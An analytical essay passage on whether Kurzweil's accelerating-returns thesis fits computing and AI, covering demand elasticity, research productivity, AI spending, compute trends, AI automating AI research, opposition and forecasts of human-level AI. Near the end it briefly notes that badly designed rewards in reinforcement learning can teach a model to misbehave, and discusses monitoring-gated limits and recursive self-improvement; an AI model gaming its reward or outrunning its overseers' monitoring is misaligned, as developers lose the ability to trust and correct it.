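In 2005 Quiggin judged that the elasticity was slightly above 1. J. W. Mason, replying to the 2012 repost, argued that the usual measurements would produce that result whatever the true elasticity was. Suppose people buy a million computers at $1,000 each in two successive years, and statisticians decide that the second year's computers are 10 percent better. They record a price fall of about 10 percent and a 10 percent rise in quantity, which implies an elasticity of about 1, even though people bought the same number of computers at the same price. Mason found something close to this in official figures. Between 2001 and 2011, the dollar value of America's stock of computers rose by only 3 percent, while the recorded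 quantity rose by 133 percent. The value of all business equipment and software rose by 39 percent, so computers became a smaller share of the total.

Mason concluded that there would be no singularity. His figures are good evidence that computer hardware was on the low side of the knife-edge in that decade, but they leave out spending that shifted from computers to phones, software and online services. They also undermine Kurzweil's complaint that statistics ignore quality, because almost all the recorded growth in computers came from adjustments for quality.

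Quiggin applied the question to AI in a second reissue in November 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the price per token has fallen steeply. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he asks whether demand will grow fast enough for companies to recover what they spend on building data centres. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

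### More research for the same growth

Another explanation for why growth did not double is diminishing returns to research. Bloom and colleagues, who found that each doubling of chip density takes ever more researchers, also studied the whole American economy. Research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. Research productivity therefore fell about 41-fold, halving roughly every 13 years.

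The decline in research productivity matters more for the whole economy than for chips. Research effort had to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep the productivity of the whole economy growing by 1 percent a year, but by only about 0.2 percent a year to keep chip density growing at the same rate. The economist Barkley Rosser had raised the possibility of diminishing returns to research in a 2005 comment on Econlib, noting that patents had multiplied for decades with little change in productivity growth.

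The economy-wide estimate is rougher than the one for chips, because a lot of research, such as work on rare diseases, improves lives without raising measured productivity much. But it still counts against Kurzweil's rule, because more money and people went into research, as his second feedback loop requires, and growth did not rise.

AI might change this by doing the research itself. The number of researchers could then grow as fast as companies can build and run computers, instead of depending on how many people train as scientists.

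### Estimates of AI's effect

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average saving in cost:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

Liang (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese essay on AI and jobs, calls the result practically nothing, since productivity normally grows by 1 to 1.5 percent a year. The method is sound for small changes, but the answer depends on what AI can do, and AI has improved a great deal since Acemoglu chose his figures. If AI cut costs by 30 percent on 30 percent of work, the same method would give productivity growth of 9 percent over ten years, or nearly a percentage point a year.

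Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, expects a larger effect that takes longer to arrive. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a translation of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that an economy is like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, semiconductors and the internet. He thinks growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links. (Jones went to work for the AI company Anthropic after finishing the article.)

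The last tasks to be automated limit how much AI can raise output. Suppose every product needs all of its tasks done in fixed proportions, and AI does some of them instantly while people move to the rest. If AI does half the work, output can at most double. At 90 percent, output can rise tenfold, and at 99 percent, a hundredfold. Spread over thirty years, a doubling adds about 2.3 percent a year and a tenfold gain adds about 8 percent.

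Resistance can lower growth by keeping weak links in place. If the law reserved a tenth of all tasks for people in this example, output could never rise more than tenfold, however good the machines became. Other weak links remain because many people want a human to teach their children or care for their parents. Still others are hard to automate even when nobody resists. Barbers, for example, haven't become much faster in a century.

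In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, compared with about 2 percent now. Even 4.7 percent a year would make a country twice as rich in fifteen years.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions at once. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what AI produces, which is Quiggin's question about demand. Firms must also find buyers and invest, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and AI must speed up research itself. If any one of these conditions fails, growth could stay below 10 percent.

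People in the AI industry often expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30 percent or more is possible. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups' forecasts remain so different because they start from different beliefs, perhaps more than because they disagree about AI.

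Growth figures could eventually settle part of the dispute. Moll and Imas report a bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year up to 2033. Kurzweil's rule would put growth at about 34 percent in that final year. FAI used growth since late 2020 to calculate how unusual a figure would have to be to count as evidence of a change. A quarter at an annual rate of 5 percent would be within the normal range, but a quarter at 10 percent would be strong evidence, unless the economy was recovering from a crisis.

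## Artificial intelligence since 2010

AI is the only case here whose most important forecasts are for dates still in the future. Nearly all its progress since about 2010 has come from neural networks, which learn from examples. Training one means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers improve, which takes an enormous number of calculations, known to researchers as compute.

### What is growing, and how fast

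AI has several growth rates, because people measure several different things.

| Measure | Recent change per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading language model | grows 5-fold |
| Cost of training it | grows 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | grows 2.5-fold |
| Compute needed for a given result, with better algorithms | falls 3-fold to 6-fold |
| Price of reaching a given test score | falls 5-fold to 10-fold |
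| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | rises 14 points |

Training compute has the longest record. Our World in Data estimates that it has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds, although about half of those models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth for the leading language models since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total.

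Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that growth. If a dollar bought 49 percent more computing each year, as it has since 2023, chips would have contributed a factor of about ten. The other factor of a thousand came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. The yearly figures give the same split, since a 1.49-fold gain in computing per dollar multiplied by a 3.5-fold rise in spending is about 5.2-fold growth. On a logarithmic scale, improvement in computing power per dollar, Kurzweil's favourite measure, therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth, and extra spending for the rest.

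Sales of AI chips are growing more slowly than in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year, or a doubling in less than five months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it had doubled every nine months since 2024. There are hints of a further slowdown since, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Newer chips are better suited to running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

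The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen faster than any hardware price. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined AI models' scores on science, mathematics and programming tests with the cost of running each test between April 2024 and November 2025. For the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, halving every four or five months. Kurzweil's 2001 formula for hardware currently implies a halving every ten and a half months.

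To find out how much of this came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins thin. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found a threefold gain a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year. The threefold figure is for the cost of running models, while the sixfold figure is for the compute needed to train them.

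The previous year's level of ability became cheaper, but the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote out more reasoning before answering. About half of the measured progress on the science test was associated with higher spending per test.

### The capabilities index and its rivals

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale because models soon reach the top score on any single test. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

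A straight line on this index is compatible with exponential growth because, under the index's assumptions, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of solving a given task by the same factor, like a step on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil's stronger claim, that growth itself speeds up, requires the points gained per year to rise. They did rise, but the pattern fits a single change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024. Nordhaus found the same pattern in computing, with one jump around the Second World War and a straight line after it.

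Progress in the same models looks very different on other measures. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. The model's average error in the first stage is called its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen four to ten times faster in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The models' capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much.

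Loss can also stay flat while ability rises. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports figures for three models that Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025. All three had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Someone could therefore use loss to argue either that AI was accelerating, by choosing OpenAI's in 2026, or that it was stagnating, by choosing Anthropic's in 2024.

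Even training compute has become a poor guide to a model's ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. The highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan concludes that the growth in ability in recent years has come mainly from better algorithms. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run.

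### How long spending can outgrow the economy

The potential rewards of AI have attracted more money than any other technology in these cases. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, some 80 percent more than the four companies spent in 2025. By Bloomberg's count in October 2026, the four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, although that figure includes leases of up to thirty years and some unrelated items.

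At first the companies paid from the profits of their other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at these five companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They have to borrow the rest. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports the Bank's warning in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one firm more likely to spread. It added that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

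Arithmetic sets an outer limit on this growth. World output in 2026 is about $123 trillion, so the four companies' spending is about 0.6 percent of it. If spending grows at a rate g and the world economy at 5 percent a year before inflation, the number of years until spending reaches a given share is

ln(given share / 0.6%) / ln((1 + g) / 1.05).

The table applies this to two shares of world output. Military spending is about 2.5 percent, and total investment, including every house, road and factory, is about 26 percent.

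| Growth in AI spending | Years until it equals military spending | Years until it equals all investment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% a year | 3 | 7 |
| 40% a year | 5 | 13 |
| 20% a year | 11 | 28 |

If four companies kept increasing their spending by 80 percent a year, the 2026 pace, they would spend as much as all the world's armed forces by about 2029 and as much as the world's total investment by about 2033. That growth therefore has to end within a few years, probably well before 2033. A precedent is British railway building, which peaked in 1847 at around 7 percent of national income and fell by more than half within three years.

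A slowdown in spending would slow AI's growth but not stop it. Chip capacity sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year because each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much capacity and buyers spend about 1.68 times as much. If spending grew only as fast as the world economy, at about 3 percent a year after inflation, capacity would grow 1.53-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to nineteen. Developers would also have less compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

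Most of the profit that would justify this spending is still a forecast. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) help explain why companies spend the money anyway. They call people who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists" and trace the outlook to Vinge, who named three forces behind the singularity: steadily accelerating technology, an explosion of machine intelligence and, in a 1993 addition, people's desire to gain an advantage over their rivals. Anyone who believes that superintelligent machines are coming has a strong reason to build them first, so the belief helps bring about those machines.

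This gives competition a different role from the one Kurzweil described. His speech-recognition firm improved its product because customers bought the better version, whereas a company competing to build human-level AI is partly spending money to secure a place in a market that doesn't exist yet. If enough investors stopped believing in that market, spending could fall without any change in the technology. Randy Isaac's description of Moore's law as a set of industry expectations fits AI at least as well as it fitted chips.

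### AI that speeds up AI research

Besides money, Kurzweil's law requires that better AI shorten the time it takes to build the next AI. By 2026, there was good evidence that this was happening at one company.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026. A later securities filing put the share above 90 percent for September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Code output is a limited measure of research, because researchers also have to decide what to try and what the results mean. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore covers who directs the work, estimating that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1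 percent in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

As an outside check, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, scores would have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

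The uncertainty is larger than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't check the result. METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the result.

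Engineers produced 45 times as much code, but the models improved only about twice as fast. This fits Jones's point about weak links, because the rest of the research limits progress once coding is automated.

Future progress depends on whether the acceleration compounds. A company that now makes two years of progress at its old pace every year will make six years' worth in the next three years if its speed stays constant. If its speed doubles again at the start of each following year, it will make 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. The second path is Kurzweil's double exponential. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR, where she works, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But there has been only one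 doubling so far, which is compatible with either path.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a major factor in the company's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

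The two statements can both be true. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep the same growth rate. If AI research also gets harder as it advances, a developer needs ever more effort to keep its growth rate constant, and AI may now be supplying that effort. Self-improvement would then be a major factor in DeepMind's progress without raising its growth rate. Alternatively, Kavukcuoglu may have been describing gains made after the October figures, or speaking more loosely.

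### Opposition to AI

Public opposition has grown along with investment, as we would expect if the objection from culture is right. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. In September, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students.

AI became a prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the industry did poorly,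 while groups that favour safety rules did well. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

Neighbours can stop data centres more easily than any other part of AI. Between May 2024 and March 2025, opponents in the United States helped to block $18 billion of data centre projects and delay $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre doubled every seven months over a period that includes most of that time.

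None of this opposition has visibly changed a growth rate yet. School bans restrict who uses AI, but no developer depends on younger students in New York for its income. The one clear slowdown, in chip sales, followed the buying rush of 2023 and came before most of the opposition.

It is too early for the curves to show an effect, however. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so if voters and councils stopped new projects in late 2026, the shortfall would appear around the end of 2028. Similarly, American nuclear output kept rising for years after reactor orders collapsed.

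Opposition would lengthen the doubling time only if the share of blocked projects kept rising, or if the threat of refusal made investors stop enlarging their plans. If opponents stopped one planned data centre in five every year, new capacity each year would be 20 percent lower than otherwise. With capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, that would be a one-time delay of three months, after which growth would continue at the same rate.

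### Developers who want to slow down

Some of the pressure to slow AI comes from the people building it, which has no close parallel in the other cases. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that his company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits on pretraining loss, and that each developer cross a limit only once it can monitor its models well enough.

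A single six-week delay is small on these curves and doesn't change the growth rate. The best score on the capabilities index rises 14 points a year, or 1.6 points in six weeks. 机器之心 reports that in November, Anthropic's strongest unreleased model was already 6.9 points ahead of its best released model on the company's own version of the index.

A lasting limit would be harder to design, because developers can improve a model in several ways. California and New York use 10^26 calculations as a threshold for the safety duties they impose on developers, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run. He also argues that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to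 misbehave. Although he works for a company that such limits would restrict, his argument is sound, and it is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that progress blocked on one route tends to continue on another.

Competition limits how much any developer will slow down. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Kurzweil gave much the same answer to Bill Joy in 2001. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause now and try to negotiate an international agreement. Such an agreement would test Kurzweil's claim that stopping the progression towards more intelligent machines would require repealing capitalism.

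### The pace of effects

Resistance may influence AI's effects on society more than it influences AI's abilities. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

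The economic record so far supports the view that technology improves faster than society changes. An index of AI capabilities has risen steeply since 2024, while American productivity grows at only about 2 percent a year. Hospitals, courts and schools need time to work out what they can trust a machine to do, and some of that time is well spent. In Lanier's example from *Time* magazine, technology also improved on schedule while daily life changed much less than forecasters expected.

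Their argument is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company can change its own methods in weeks, needs no regulator's permission to let a model run experiments, and can check many of the results by computer. Institutions could therefore delay AI's effects on medicine or law for decades while doing little to slow the growth of its abilities. If that growth kept accelerating, though, the pressure on slow institutions would also increase.

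### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, a date that now looks much less eccentric than it did. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI", his term for a basic form of human-level AI, before 2028. Such forecasts can still fail badly. Fisher and Severini give the example of Henry Adams, an American historian who proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 based on the doubling of coal production. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

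Whether Kurzweil is right will depend partly on the test. In 2002 he made a public bet of $20,000 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Judges in a Turing test converse in writing with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. Under the bet's rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must fool at least two of the judges and be ranked at least as human as two of the people. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73 percent of the time when it played a character. But those conversations lasted five minutes, and an expert with two hours can probe much further.

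A broader definition of human-level AI, covering everything an educated person can do, is harder to meet because AI's abilities are so uneven. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined, which is half of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. A month later, Artificial Analysis tested general language models on controlling a simulated humanoid robot, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Kurzweil's date may prove slightly too late for conversation and most computer work, but it looks too early for the full range of what a person can do, including physical work.

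Even if the date is right, AI has developed differently from how Kurzweil predicted. Hardware with the computing power he estimates for a human brain still costs far more than $1,000. He also expected brain scans to reveal the brain's methods in enough detail to copy them in software by the late 2020s, but the software came mainly from training very large networks on human-written text. Developers made up for expensive hardware with better algorithms and far more spending than his curve required.

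Kurzweil can fairly answer that he always expected paradigms to change and money to follow success, and he wrote in 2005 that software was improving as well as hardware. But he derived his date by extending a hardware curve, and hardware progressed more slowly than he predicted. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 because a few companies were willing to spend $740 billion in a year, he will have been right about the timing for largely the wrong reason. If the boom had begun five years later, he could have been wrong even with the same chips.

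If human-level AI arrives later than Kurzweil predicted, it could support his theory better than if it arrives on time. If spending levelled off in 2028 but progress still sped up because AI was doing more of the research with a fixed supply of chips, human-level AI might arrive in 2032. Kurzweil would lose his bet with Kapor, but the feedback loop at the centre of his law would have worked without ever-larger budgets.
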